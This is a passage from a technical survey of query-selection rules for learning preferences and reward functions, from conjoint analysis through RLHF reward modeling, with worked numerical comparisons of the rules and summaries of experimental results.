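The reply also fails if the model of the answers is wrong. The 41% error arose because the analysis assumed a single set of weights for people who differed, so it could not represent how each person's own weights influenced the questions they received. Hauser and Toubia also found that hierarchical Bayes estimates of the population averages were too low with ACA's questions, even though this method allows people to differ. If the likelihood argument is right, such a large bias points to missing data or another fault in the model or its prior.

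A designer can guard against these problems by choosing the first queries independently of the respondent, storing every answer that influences a later query, and including all those answers in the final model. A few random queries at the end provide a check on the estimates, because the adaptive program did not use those estimates to choose them.

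## Query selection rules in preference-based reinforcement learning

In a conjoint study, the available products stay the same throughout. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the program usually trains on the estimated reward while people are still answering queries, so its behaviour and the trajectories people can compare keep changing. The reward function is also often a neural network, without a short list of weights whose covariance matrix a program could update. Researchers in this field have therefore mostly used selection rules, called acquisition functions, that score many candidate pairs and send the best ones to the respondent.

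### Disagreement between reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and the reward estimate was the average of three neural networks. Each network trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so the three tend to differ where the answers leave the reward uncertain. The program selected queries as follows:

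1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the respondent will see, all from the program's own trajectories.
2. Compute with each network which clip the respondent will probably prefer.
3. Calculate the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
4. Show the respondent the pairs with the highest variance.

Programs trained on 700 human answers per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers given in less than an hour.

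The selection rule contributed less to this success than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 synthetic answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. They call their rule "a crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. One likely reason is that the rule estimates variance from only three networks. If the networks' predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of that estimate is as large as the variance itself, so many of the highest-scoring pairs score high by chance.

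Collecting all the queries at the start of training did more damage. The reward networks then captured only part of the true reward, because the program later reached situations that no one had compared. In the game Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. No selection rule can prevent this if the candidate queries don't include the relevant behaviour.

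### Entropy and the supply of clips

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, considered three ways to select queries: uniformly at random, by the disagreement of an ensemble, and by entropy. The entropy of a predicted answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$. A program that maximizes entropy therefore asks about the pairs that it predicts to be closest to a tie. This is utility balance under another name, and it has the same weakness: two almost identical clips score very highly.

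Lee and colleagues would ideally have picked the queries that most improve the program's later behaviour, but calculating this involves all the trajectories that a retrained program might produce. They therefore put much of their effort into the pool of candidate queries. An untrained program acts at random, so its clips cover few situations and show incoherent movements that are hard to judge. To improve these clips, their method, PEBBLE, first trains the program without any human answers, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far.

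Respondents start comparing clips only after the exploration phase. Whenever the reward estimate changes, the program recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience, so a new answer affects what it learns from old trajectories. Lee and colleagues found that the exploration phase substantially increased the value of the queries. In terms of the information matrix, this may be because more varied clips give longer difference vectors that point in more directions.

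### Volume removal

In robotics, a second line of work kept the linear reward $w \cdot \phi$ of choice models, with features such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced a rule that became popular there. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights and represents it by samples:

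1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from the current distribution, for example a thousand.
2. For each candidate query, average the probability of choosing option A over these samples. Call the average $\bar p$.
3. Ask the query for which the smaller of $\bar p$ and $1 - \bar p$ is largest.
4. Multiply the distribution at each $w$ by the probability of the observed answer under $w$, and start again.

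The "volume" in the name is the total of the distribution before anyone rescales it to add up to 1. If the respondent picks A, the fourth step shrinks this total from 1 to $\bar p$, so the answer removes $1 - \bar p$. Averaged over both answers, the expected volume removed is

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\bar p\,(1-\bar p).$$

This is closely related to the cuts of the polyhedral method. If the respondent never makes errors, each set of weights predicts one answer with certainty, and $\bar p$ is the share $\pi$ of the distribution that favours option A. The expected remaining volume is then $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$, which the polyhedral method is designed to minimize. With the logit model, the cut is soft, as in the probabilistic version of the polyhedral method.

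Sadigh and colleagues used a program that searched the continuous space of possible movements, rather than a list of queries, for the pair of trajectories that would remove the most volume. In a simulated driving task, its estimate approached the true reward faster than those of programs that chose queries without regard to information or did not construct new trajectories.

### Why two identical trajectories remove the most volume

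Suppose the table-clearing robot shows its owner the same trajectory twice. The owner picks the first copy with probability one half whatever the weights are, so $\bar p = 1/2$ and the expected volume removed is 0.5, the highest possible value. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a query with $K$ identical trajectories always reaches the upper limit of $1 - 1/K$.

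The problem comes from measuring the distribution before rescaling it. The answer halves the probability of every set of weights, so the measured volume falls by half, but rescaling restores the original distribution. The polyhedral method avoids this problem because it assumes that answers contain no errors, so a query can remove half the region only if it separates that half from the other.

The same flaw weakens a theoretical guarantee from Sadigh and colleagues, who proved that picking the best query at each step eventually removes almost as much volume as the best possible adaptive strategy. With three times as many queries, for example, it removes at least 95% as much. But ten queries that each compare two identical trajectories remove 99.9% of the volume and provide no information, so the guarantee is weak evidence of how quickly a program learns.

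Volume removal nevertheless worked in practice. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization problem. A program searching a continuous space of trajectories often stops at a local optimum. That query can be more informative than the useless global optimum, so a better search algorithm could make the queries worse.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from preferences, also contains a rule called disagreement. The program searches for suitable sets of weights and then plans a trajectory for each, similar to how the polyhedral method constructs its options. This is different from disagreement between neural networks. Trajectories that suit different weights will usually look different.

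### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* replaces volume with mutual information, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the distribution over the weights. Calculating the entropy of a distribution over many weights is hard, but the same quantity has a second form that involves only the answers:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of choosing option A under the $i$-th of the $M$ sampled weight vectors. The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer. The second measures how uncertain the respondent would be, averaged over the sampled weight vectors. A query scores highly if the program cannot predict the answer but the respondent could give it with confidence.

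Suppose speed and care vary by degree, and the designer considers two sets of weights equally likely: (2, 1) for an owner who cares more about speed, and (1, 2) for one who cares more about breakages. The table compares three queries. Information gain is measured in bits, so a gain of 1 would mean that the designer could tell from the answer which set is correct.

| Option A against option B | P(A) with weights (2, 1) | P(A) with weights (1, 2) | Volume removed | Information gain |
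|---|---|---|---|---|
| two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| one unit faster against one unit more careful | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| three units faster against three units more careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish these queries because $\bar p$ is one half in each. Information gain is zero, its minimum, for the identical trajectories because the program's uncertainty about the answer comes entirely from the respondent's own uncertainty. It is high for the last query because either owner would find the choice easy and the answer would almost identify the owner. Both calculations use the same samples and about the same amount of computation.

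*Asking Easy Questions* also claimed a guarantee for choosing the most informative query at each step, similar to the one for volume removal. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues no longer make this claim. The proof requires a form of diminishing returns that also holds when queries depend on earlier answers, and information gain does not have this property. Information gain is a better measure of a single query's value than volume removal, but no theorem shows that a sequence of queries chosen this way is close to the best possible sequence.

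The 2019 paper also derives a rule for when to stop asking queries. The designer gives each query a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtracts it from the information gain. The program stops when this difference is negative for every remaining query. In simulations, this rule came close to the highest total of information minus penalties. The proof relies on an answer being worth no more later than it is now, which is true on average for queries fixed in advance. An adaptive program may do better by continuing, because a high-penalty query can reveal which low-penalty query to ask next. A program that looks only one step ahead might therefore stop too early.

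### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared the two rules on a list of 500,000 random queries in simulations of a car, two kinds of robot and an abstract control system. They drew 100 sets of true weights at random and measured the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which does not depend on the length of the weight vector. Maximizing information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. Simulated respondents also gave fewer wrong answers under this rule, particularly to the first few queries.

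Letting respondents answer "about equal" solves part of the problem with volume removal. In the model used for these simulations, a person facing two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. A query with two identical trajectories then removes a volume of 0.64, slightly less than the maximum of two thirds for three possible answers. The extra option helped volume removal considerably, but information gain still did better.

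Two studies with real people followed. In the first, 15 participants watched a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws an object into a basket. In the second, 12 participants watched a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each query. After each query, they rated how easy the choice had been from 1 to 7.

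- Participants rated the queries from information gain as significantly easier in all three tasks.
- In both simulated tasks, they reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart.
- At the end of the simulated tasks, they saw the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

These are good reasons to prefer information gain to volume removal, but the participants answered no random queries for comparison, so the studies did not measure how much active selection helped. In the simulations, respondents made only slightly fewer errors with information gain than with random queries. Volume removal was a weak baseline for error rates, since it tends to produce pairs that are hard to tell apart.

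Bıyık, Losey and colleagues also tested how much a demonstration can reduce the number of queries. Before the queries, a person operates the robot once, and the program uses the recorded trajectory to form its prior over the weights. In three simulated tasks, ten queries after one demonstration gave estimates as accurate as those from 20 to 35 queries without one. In a task where good demonstrations were hard to give, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, because they concentrated the prior too strongly on the wrong weights. It is better to collect demonstrations before asking queries, since the program can then adapt its queries to them.

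### The rules on one scale

These rules look quite different, but with a two-option query most of them depend on the same two numbers. Let $m$ be the predicted utility difference and $v^2$ its variance under the current belief, as in the ellipsoidal method, and let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the predicted choice probability. The slope of $\sigma$ at $m$ is $p(1-p)$. If $v^2$ is small, the choice probability therefore varies across the belief with a variance of about $[p(1-p)]^2v^2$. The scores follow from this:

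- **Ensemble disagreement** is this variance itself, $[p(1-p)]^2v^2$, provided that the networks differ about as much as the belief does.
- **Information gain** is the difference between the entropy of the average probability and the average entropy. The second derivative of $H$ is $-1/(p(1-p))$ with natural logarithms, so the difference is about half of $[p(1-p)]^2v^2/(p(1-p))$, or $\tfrac12 p(1-p)v^2$.
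- **D-optimality** uses the gain in the log determinant, $\log(1 + p(1-p)v^2)$, which is about $p(1-p)v^2$. This is twice the information gain because the entropy of a normal distribution contains half the log determinant of its covariance matrix.
- **Entropy and volume removal** are about $H(p)$ and $2p(1-p)$. Neither contains $v^2$, and they always rank two-option queries in the same order.
- **Maximum difference**, a rule for a designer who only wants clear-cut comparisons, is $|m| = |\log(p/(1-p))|$. It ignores $v^2$ too.

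If all candidates have the same $v^2$, every rule except maximum difference selects the one closest to a tie. The choice of rule matters when the program is more uncertain about some utility differences than others. Suppose it has three candidates. Query A is an exact tie with little uncertainty ($p = 0.5$, $v^2 = 0.05$). Query B has a clear favourite and more uncertainty ($p = 0.9$, $v^2 = 0.2$). The answer to query C seems almost certain, although the size of the difference is very uncertain ($p = 0.98$, $v^2 = 0.6$).

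| Rule | A | B | C | Selected query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 0.0124 | 0.0178 | 0.0117 | B |
| Information gain (natural logarithms) | 0.0063 | 0.0090 | 0.0059 | B |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.0031 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 | A |
| Entropy (natural logarithms) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.10 | A |
| Volume removal | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | A |
| Maximum difference | 0 | 2.2 | 3.9 | C |

Entropy and volume removal favour A because its answer is the least predictable, even though the program already has a fairly precise estimate of the utility difference. Maximum difference favours C because its predicted gap is large, but the respondent will almost certainly give the expected answer. B gives the most information about the weights because its uncertainty is four times that of A, which outweighs the fall in $p(1-p)$ from 0.25 for A to 0.09 for B.

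Ensemble disagreement takes $v^2$ into account, but it counts the factor $p(1-p)$ twice. It measures how much the predicted probabilities differ, but not how many answers are needed to detect the difference. Distinguishing a probability of 0.50 from 0.52 takes roughly nine times as many answers as distinguishing 0.96 from 0.98, because the rarer answer is twice as common at 0.96 as at 0.98. Disagreement treats the two differences as equal. This may be another reason it sometimes did worse than random selection, though Christiano and colleagues did not test this explanation.

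The approximations are less accurate when $v^2$ is large. Averaging over a normal distribution of utility differences gives information gains of 0.0061 for A, 0.0093 for B and 0.0075 for C. C now ranks above A, but B remains the best.

The ranking also depends on the model of response error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the reward difference is. Under this assumption, the probability of choosing the favourite in query C falls from 0.98 to about 0.93, and random answering accounts for nearly three quarters of the choices against the favourite. The information gains for A, B and C become 0.0051, 0.0054 and 0.0015, so B is only slightly better than A. If people answer at random 20% of the time, A is the best query. A designer who suspects careless answers therefore has good reason to choose a query closer to a tie than the one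 that is best under the logit model.

A program that already trains several networks can select queries by information gain instead of disagreement with almost no extra computation. It only has to subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. This corrects the double factor but not the noise from using only three networks.

### Why the best ten queries make a poor batch

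Selecting one query at a time makes people wait between queries. In one of the studies by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, the program needed about 45 seconds to generate each query, and several participants complained. The program also can't use answers from many people at once if each query depends on the previous answer. A batch of queries solves both problems, but the program then has to choose all the queries without knowing the answer to any of them.

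Taking the ten queries with the highest scores often produces a batch of near-duplicates, because similar difference vectors have similar scores. Exhaustive search for the best batch is impossible in practice, since there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten queries from a list of just 200.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, tested several shortcuts for choosing ten queries from the 200 highest-scoring ones. One divides the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each. Another does the same but considers only queries on the outer boundary of the set. The third, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two queries with the closest difference vectors and discards the one with the lower score, until ten are left.

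In simulations of an abstract system whose features could vary freely, all three methods learned significantly faster than choosing the ten highest-scoring queries. Successive elimination did best of the three on average, though not significantly better than the boundary method. Selecting queries one at a time did better still, as expected, since each query can use all the previous answers. However, it did poorly in two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and throwing an object. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the search for new trajectories had stopped at poor local optima.

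Batches reduced the average computing time per query from 79–189 seconds to 4–6 seconds. Part of the reduction came from the batch methods picking queries from a list of 500,000 prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method constructed new trajectories for each query. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this difference but argue that selecting one query at a time would still be slow with a list, because the program has to draw new samples of the weights after every answer.

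Ten people also answered 150 queries selected by successive elimination for each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in a simple scenario, and about 100 for throwing an object. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that the method works with real people but not that it needs fewer answers than random selection.

### A determinant for batches

D-optimality handles redundancy automatically. If a batch contains queries with difference vectors $x_1, \dots, x_b$, and $\Sigma$ is the current covariance matrix of the weights, the batch multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by

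$$\det(I + G), \qquad G_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}\;\, x_i^\top \Sigma\, x_j .$$

Each diagonal entry of $G$ is one query's separate contribution, $p(1-p)v^2$, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much the queries overlap. For two queries, the determinant is $(1+G_{11})(1+G_{22}) - G_{12}^2$, so overlap always lowers it.

Suppose the designer of the table-clearing robot has independent priors on the two weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a contribution of 2 and do not overlap, so asking both multiplies the determinant by 9. Asking (1, 1) twice multiplies it by 5. Asking (1, 0) and (0, 1) multiplies it by only 4 because these queries are less informative, even though they do not overlap. Since answers contain errors, repeating a good query can be more useful than asking two different but weaker ones.

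Redundancy matters less when each answer provides little information. Query B from the earlier comparison contributes only 0.018. Asking it twice yields 1% less information than asking two equally informative queries that don't overlap, and asking it ten times yields 7% less than asking ten such queries. Diversity is therefore most valuable early on, when a single answer can still change the estimates a lot.

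Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a different determinant. It comes from determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items. The program builds a matrix with the entries

$$L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where $q_i$ is the information gain of query $i$, possibly raised to a power, and $\tau$ determines how close two difference vectors must be to count as similar. The aim is to find the ten queries whose rows and columns of $L$ have the largest determinant. This is again too hard to solve exactly, so the program starts with one query and keeps adding whichever query increases the determinant the most. Biyik and colleagues report that this method learned better than the clustering methods and successive elimination.

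If two queries have the same difference vector, the determinant of $L$ is zero. The method therefore never repeats a query while distinct ones with a positive score are available, whereas D-optimality sometimes would. However, the method can treat two queries that differ only in the order of their options as very different, even though they offer the same choice, because their difference vectors, $x$ and $-x$, may be far apart. The clustering methods and successive elimination have the same problem because they also use the distance between difference vectors. Reversing the order of the options doesn't change the D-optimal determinant, because negating a difference vector only reverses the signs of one row and one column of $G$.

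Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger as learning proceeds. The first answers change the estimates the most, so using each answer to select the next query helps most early on. Later answers change the estimates less, so selecting many queries at once does little harm.

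## Estimating the whole reward function or only what a decision needs

D-optimality measures precision across all the weights together. Most people who collect preferences want something narrower, such as the best program for a robot, the right order of two responses, or the price at which a product feature pays for itself. If some combinations of weights don't affect that result, answers about them are wasted.

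Suppose the table-clearing robot can work fast or carefully but not both, although a simulator can show the owner all four kinds of trajectory. The designer starts with independent normal beliefs about the two weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The choice of program depends only on which weight is larger. The queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) score equally on D-optimality, but an answer to (1, 1) gives information only about the sum of the weights, which is independent of their difference under these beliefs. If the true weights are 1 and 2, a hundred answers to (1, 1) shrink the area of the confidence region by about 84% but leave the probability that careful work is better at exactly 50%. After a single answer to (1, −1), the probability that the owner's chosen way of working is better rises to 83%.

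### Designing for a manager's decision

Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, discuss a manufacturer who may add up to five features to an electronic device, each at a cost of $16.50. Let $w_k$ be the weight on a feature and $w_p$ the (negative) weight on one dollar of price. The feature is worth adding if

$$m_k = w_k + 16.5\,w_p > 0 .$$

The manufacturer needs precise estimates of the five quantities $m_k$, and the separate weights matter only because they determine these quantities. If each row of a matrix $L$ holds the coefficients of one such quantity, the estimates of the quantities have the covariance matrix $L\,\Sigma\,L^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weight estimates. Toubia and Hauser apply the A- and D-criteria to this matrix instead of to $\Sigma$, and they let the manager give some decisions more importance than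 others.

In their example with 12 graded questions, an orthogonal design estimates every weight equally well, but the variance of each $m_k$ is 11% higher than the variance of a single weight. A better design moves the prices away from their extremes and closer to the cost of the features. It estimates the price weight less precisely but reduces the average variance of the $m_k$ by 9.8%. The same approach gave the same gain with choice queries. Over 1,000 randomly generated sets of decisions, the average gain was about 9%, and it rose to 14% when the decisions also differed in importance. The largest gain was 30.5%, in an example about a restaurant chain. With 300 respondents at $450 each, a 10% gain is worth $13,500.

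If there are as many decision quantities as weights and none is redundant, then $\det(L\Sigma L^\top) = \det(L)^2 \det \Sigma$, and the best design is the ordinary D-optimal one. The determinant version therefore helps only if the decisions involve fewer independent quantities than there are weights.

In environmental economics the quantity of interest is usually willingness to pay itself, $-w_k/w_p$. C-efficiency is the criterion that minimizes its variance. Rose and Scarpa credit Kanninen with introducing it in 1993 and derive the variance from a linear approximation:

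$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(-\frac{\hat w_k}{\hat w_p}\right) \approx \frac{1}{w_p^2}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_k) - 2\,\frac{w_k}{w_p}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w_k, \hat w_p) + \frac{w_k^2}{w_p^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_p)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of $m_k$ with the true willingness to pay in place of $16.50, so the two criteria are closely related.

Rose and Scarpa compared fifteen designs of 20 queries, each with two new policies and the status quo as options. The C-efficient design needed 11 to 14% fewer answers than the D-efficient one for significant estimates of willingness to pay for the three features, but more than three times as many for significant estimates of the weights. For the constant that measures people's attachment to the status quo, which its criterion left out, it needed 37 repetitions of the whole design, compared with 7 for the D-efficient design. Adding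 the constant to the criterion cut this to 6 but eliminated its advantage in estimating willingness to pay for the features. Rose and Scarpa also say analysts should calculate willingness to pay only from weights that are themselves significant. By that standard, the D-efficient design was better even for estimating willingness to pay.

### The value of information

All these criteria reward precision even when the decision is already obvious. If a feature that costs $16.50 is almost certainly worth at least $60, nobody needs a better estimate of its value. The expected value of information takes this into account. It is the amount by which an answer should improve the option that the designer finally picks:

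$$\mathrm{EVOI} = \sum_y P(y)\, \max_a E[V_a \mid y] \;-\; \max_a E[V_a].$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers and $a$ over the options available for the final decision. If the same option stays best whatever the respondent answers, the value is zero. In the robot example, the value is zero for (1, 1) and 0.96 units of utility for (1, −1). Knowing the weights exactly would be worth 1.13, so the answer to (1, −1) provides most of the possible benefit.

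Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, brought a version of this idea to reinforcement learning. Every query compares the best trajectory so far with a new one, and the program looks for the new trajectory that maximizes

$$E_w\big[\max(w \cdot \phi_{\text{new}},\; w \cdot \phi_{\text{best}})\big],$$

the expected utility of whichever trajectory the expert will prefer. A new trajectory scores well if it has a fair chance of being much better, even if its average utility is low. Computing the expectation exactly is too slow with many features. The program therefore splits the weights that fit the earlier answers into those that favour the new trajectory and those that favour the old one, and represents each group by a single central point. It also estimates roughly how probable each group is.

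Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. After only about 15 comparisons, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from an expert's demonstration. However, the simulated expert made no errors, and neither task included a comparison with randomly chosen queries. In a separate test of the selection rule alone, its advantage over random selection disappeared as the number of features rose from 10 to 100.

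The expected value of information also measures only the benefit of the next answer. Suppose the designer considers weights of (1, 2) nine times as likely as (2, 1), and the owner's answers to (1, −1) are right 73% of the time. One answer in favour of speed changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and a second changes them to about 1.2 to 1. Careful work remains the better choice until a third answer favours speed. The value of one more answer is therefore zero, although three answers together could change the decision.

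### Asking only about policies that might be best

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by measuring how much information a query gives about the decision instead of how much it changes the decision. In their introductory example, a robot has four steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs only two queries, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

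In general, their method (IDRL) works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on each. These policies are the candidates for the best one.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query that gives the most information about this difference.

With a linear reward and a normal belief, the earlier formula for the ellipsoidal method shows what the third step does. If an answer multiplies the variance of the query's own utility difference by $r$, it multiplies the variance of the difference between the two policies by

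$$1 - (1-r)\,\rho^2 ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two differences. For the robot that works either fast or carefully, $\rho$ is 0 for the query (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1).

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 clips of behaviour. The table gives the regret, the total reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one.

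| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries along the entire corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, then about clips farther along as the learned policy advanced. Its reward estimates were not necessarily more accurate overall, but they were accurate in the parts of the corridor that mattered for choosing a policy. An IDRL run with 20 updates took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other rules.

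IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a driving task with a linear reward, it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. With neural-network rewards and 1,400 synthetic comparisons per task, it learned faster on average over a set of standard simulated robots but did worse than random selection on a few of them. All the answers in these experiments were simulated.

### Getting the order of every pair right

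A reward model for a language model has to compare many pairs of responses, not just a few policies. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) therefore try to learn the correct sign of the utility difference $w \cdot x$ for every pair in a given pool. They assume a linear reward and no exact ties.

They start from the confidence interval for each pair's utility difference. D- and G-optimality depend on the widths of these intervals but not on their positions. A wide interval from 1 to 4 already shows which response is better, while a narrow one from −0.1 to 0.2 does not.

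If $M$ is the information per answer, the half-width of a pair's interval after $n$ answers is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top M^{-1}x / n}$. The sign is settled once this is less than $|w \cdot x|$. The best design therefore minimizes the largest value of

$$\frac{x^\top M^{-1} x}{(w \cdot x)^2}$$

over all pairs in the pool. G-optimality, in its unweighted form, has the same numerator but no denominator. Dividing by the squared gap means that a pair close to a tie needs a much smaller variance than a clear-cut one. Call the minimum $\rho^*$. It measures how hard the particular pool is.

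Since the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm estimates them in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal batch. In each later round it drops pairs whose estimated gap is large enough, halves the gap it aims to detect, and computes a new design for the remaining pairs. At the end it repeats all the queries from these rounds and estimates the weights from the new answers alone, because the confidence bound does not hold for queries that depend on earlier answers.

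Zhao and Jun prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the final weights give every pair the right sign. The number of answers is of the order of $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, plus terms that do not depend on the smallest gap in the same way. They also prove that any method with this reliability needs on average at least

$$8\,p_B(1-p_B)\,\rho^* \log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

answers, where $p_B$ is the choice probability at the largest utility difference in the pool. The main term of their guarantee is therefore close to the best possible if no difference is very large. The factor in front of $\rho^*$ is 1.6 if differences reach 1 and only 0.05 if they reach 5.

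The remaining terms are large. For 100 pairs with ten features, differences of up to 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula for the opening batch alone gives well over two million answers. The theorem shows how the number of answers needed grows as the gaps shrink, but the algorithm is impractical with those constants. Zhao and Jun use a much smaller opening batch in their own simulation.

They also propose a simpler greedy rule: ask about the pair with the largest value of

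$$(\text{half-width of the interval}) - |\hat w \cdot x| .$$

This is the distance by which the interval extends past zero on its shorter side. In the earlier comparison of selection rules, D-optimality selected B, the query with a clear favourite, from three candidates. With intervals of two standard deviations on either side, only A, the exact tie, has an unsettled sign, so the greedy rule selects A.

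A special case shows how many answers this can save. Suppose each of $K$ pairs depends on a different weight, and all the weights are 1 except for one small weight $\epsilon$. Active Preference Optimization (APO), a method by Das and colleagues, always selects the pair with the widest interval, so it keeps asking about all the pairs until the hardest one is settled. This takes about $K/\epsilon^2$ answers. The greedy rule stops asking about each easy pair once its sign is clear, so it needs about $K + 1/\epsilon^2$ answers. With 50 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, APO needs about 5,000 answers and the greedy rule about 150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

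### Results on real preference data

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. They took the features from a small language model, Gemma 2, which they kept fixed, and trained only the weights on those features. They selected pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs.

The greedy rule predicted choices on unseen pairs more accurately than random selection, D-optimality, APO and two other rules. Uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pair closest to an estimated tie, started slowly but eventually almost caught up with the greedy rule. D-optimal selection did well early on but improved little towards the end. Zhao and Jun attribute this to D-optimality ignoring the answers, which is not quite right for the formula they give. The answers still affect the factor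 $p(1-p)$, although this influence is weak compared with that of an interval's position.

They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the reward models chose among eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two larger reward models scored their choices. On average, the greedy rule led to higher-scoring choices than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimality was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because reward models scored the choices, the test does not directly show that people would prefer the selected responses.

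### Near-ties and moderately uneven queries

It may seem contradictory that near-ties deserve the most queries here, when the most informative query about a single weight is one where the better option wins 92% of the time. Both results follow from the earlier formula for sample sizes. If a designer asks only about one pair with utility difference $u$, the estimate of $u$ reaches significance at the 5% level after about

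$$n = \frac{1.96^2}{u^2\,p(1-p)}$$

answers.

| Utility difference $u$ | Probability of choosing the better option | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 1,540 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 390 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 9 |

Near-ties need many answers because each answer gives little information. If the designer can construct new options, it is better to enlarge the difference between the options. For example, one trajectory in a pair might be slightly faster and the other slightly more careful, with $u = 0.2$. Multiplying both feature differences by twelve raises $u$ to 2.4 without changing its sign. Nine answers to the enlarged query are then enough to settle the order of the original pair, as long as the linear model holds over the wider range.

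Zhao and Jun's criterion allows for this. Its denominator concerns the pairs that must be ordered correctly, and the queries can use different pairs. Multiplying $x$ by a constant also leaves the ratio unchanged, so two almost identical responses get no extra weight just for being similar. The hard pairs are those whose large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel. In a fixed pool of written responses, the designer cannot enlarge such a trade-off, so asking about the near-tie may be the only way to learn about it.

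Concentrating questions on near-ties can work worse than choosing questions at random. In a simulation with 15 features, Zhao and Jun mixed 60 clear-cut pairs, whose feature differences pointed in many directions, with 40 near-ties, whose differences shared one direction apart from differences in overall value. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the near-ties and left wide intervals for many of the clear-cut pairs. It settled which option was better in far fewer pairs than any other rule, including random selection. The round-based design settled the most pairs after both 10,000 and 20,000 answers.

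Whether near-ties are worth this effort depends on how much a mistake matters. By Zhao and Jun's standard, reversing a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 is as bad as reversing one whose rewards differ by 3. But someone who only wants good responses loses just 0.1 units of reward by reversing the first pair, and avoiding that loss hardly justifies collecting 1,540 answers.

### What regret guarantees hide

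Regret weights mistakes by how much reward they lose. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, on the prompt where this loss is largest. The method computes a nearly G-optimal design for the whole pool, collects all the answers at once and then estimates the weights. It needs no feedback between queries, which suits the way companies usually hire annotators.

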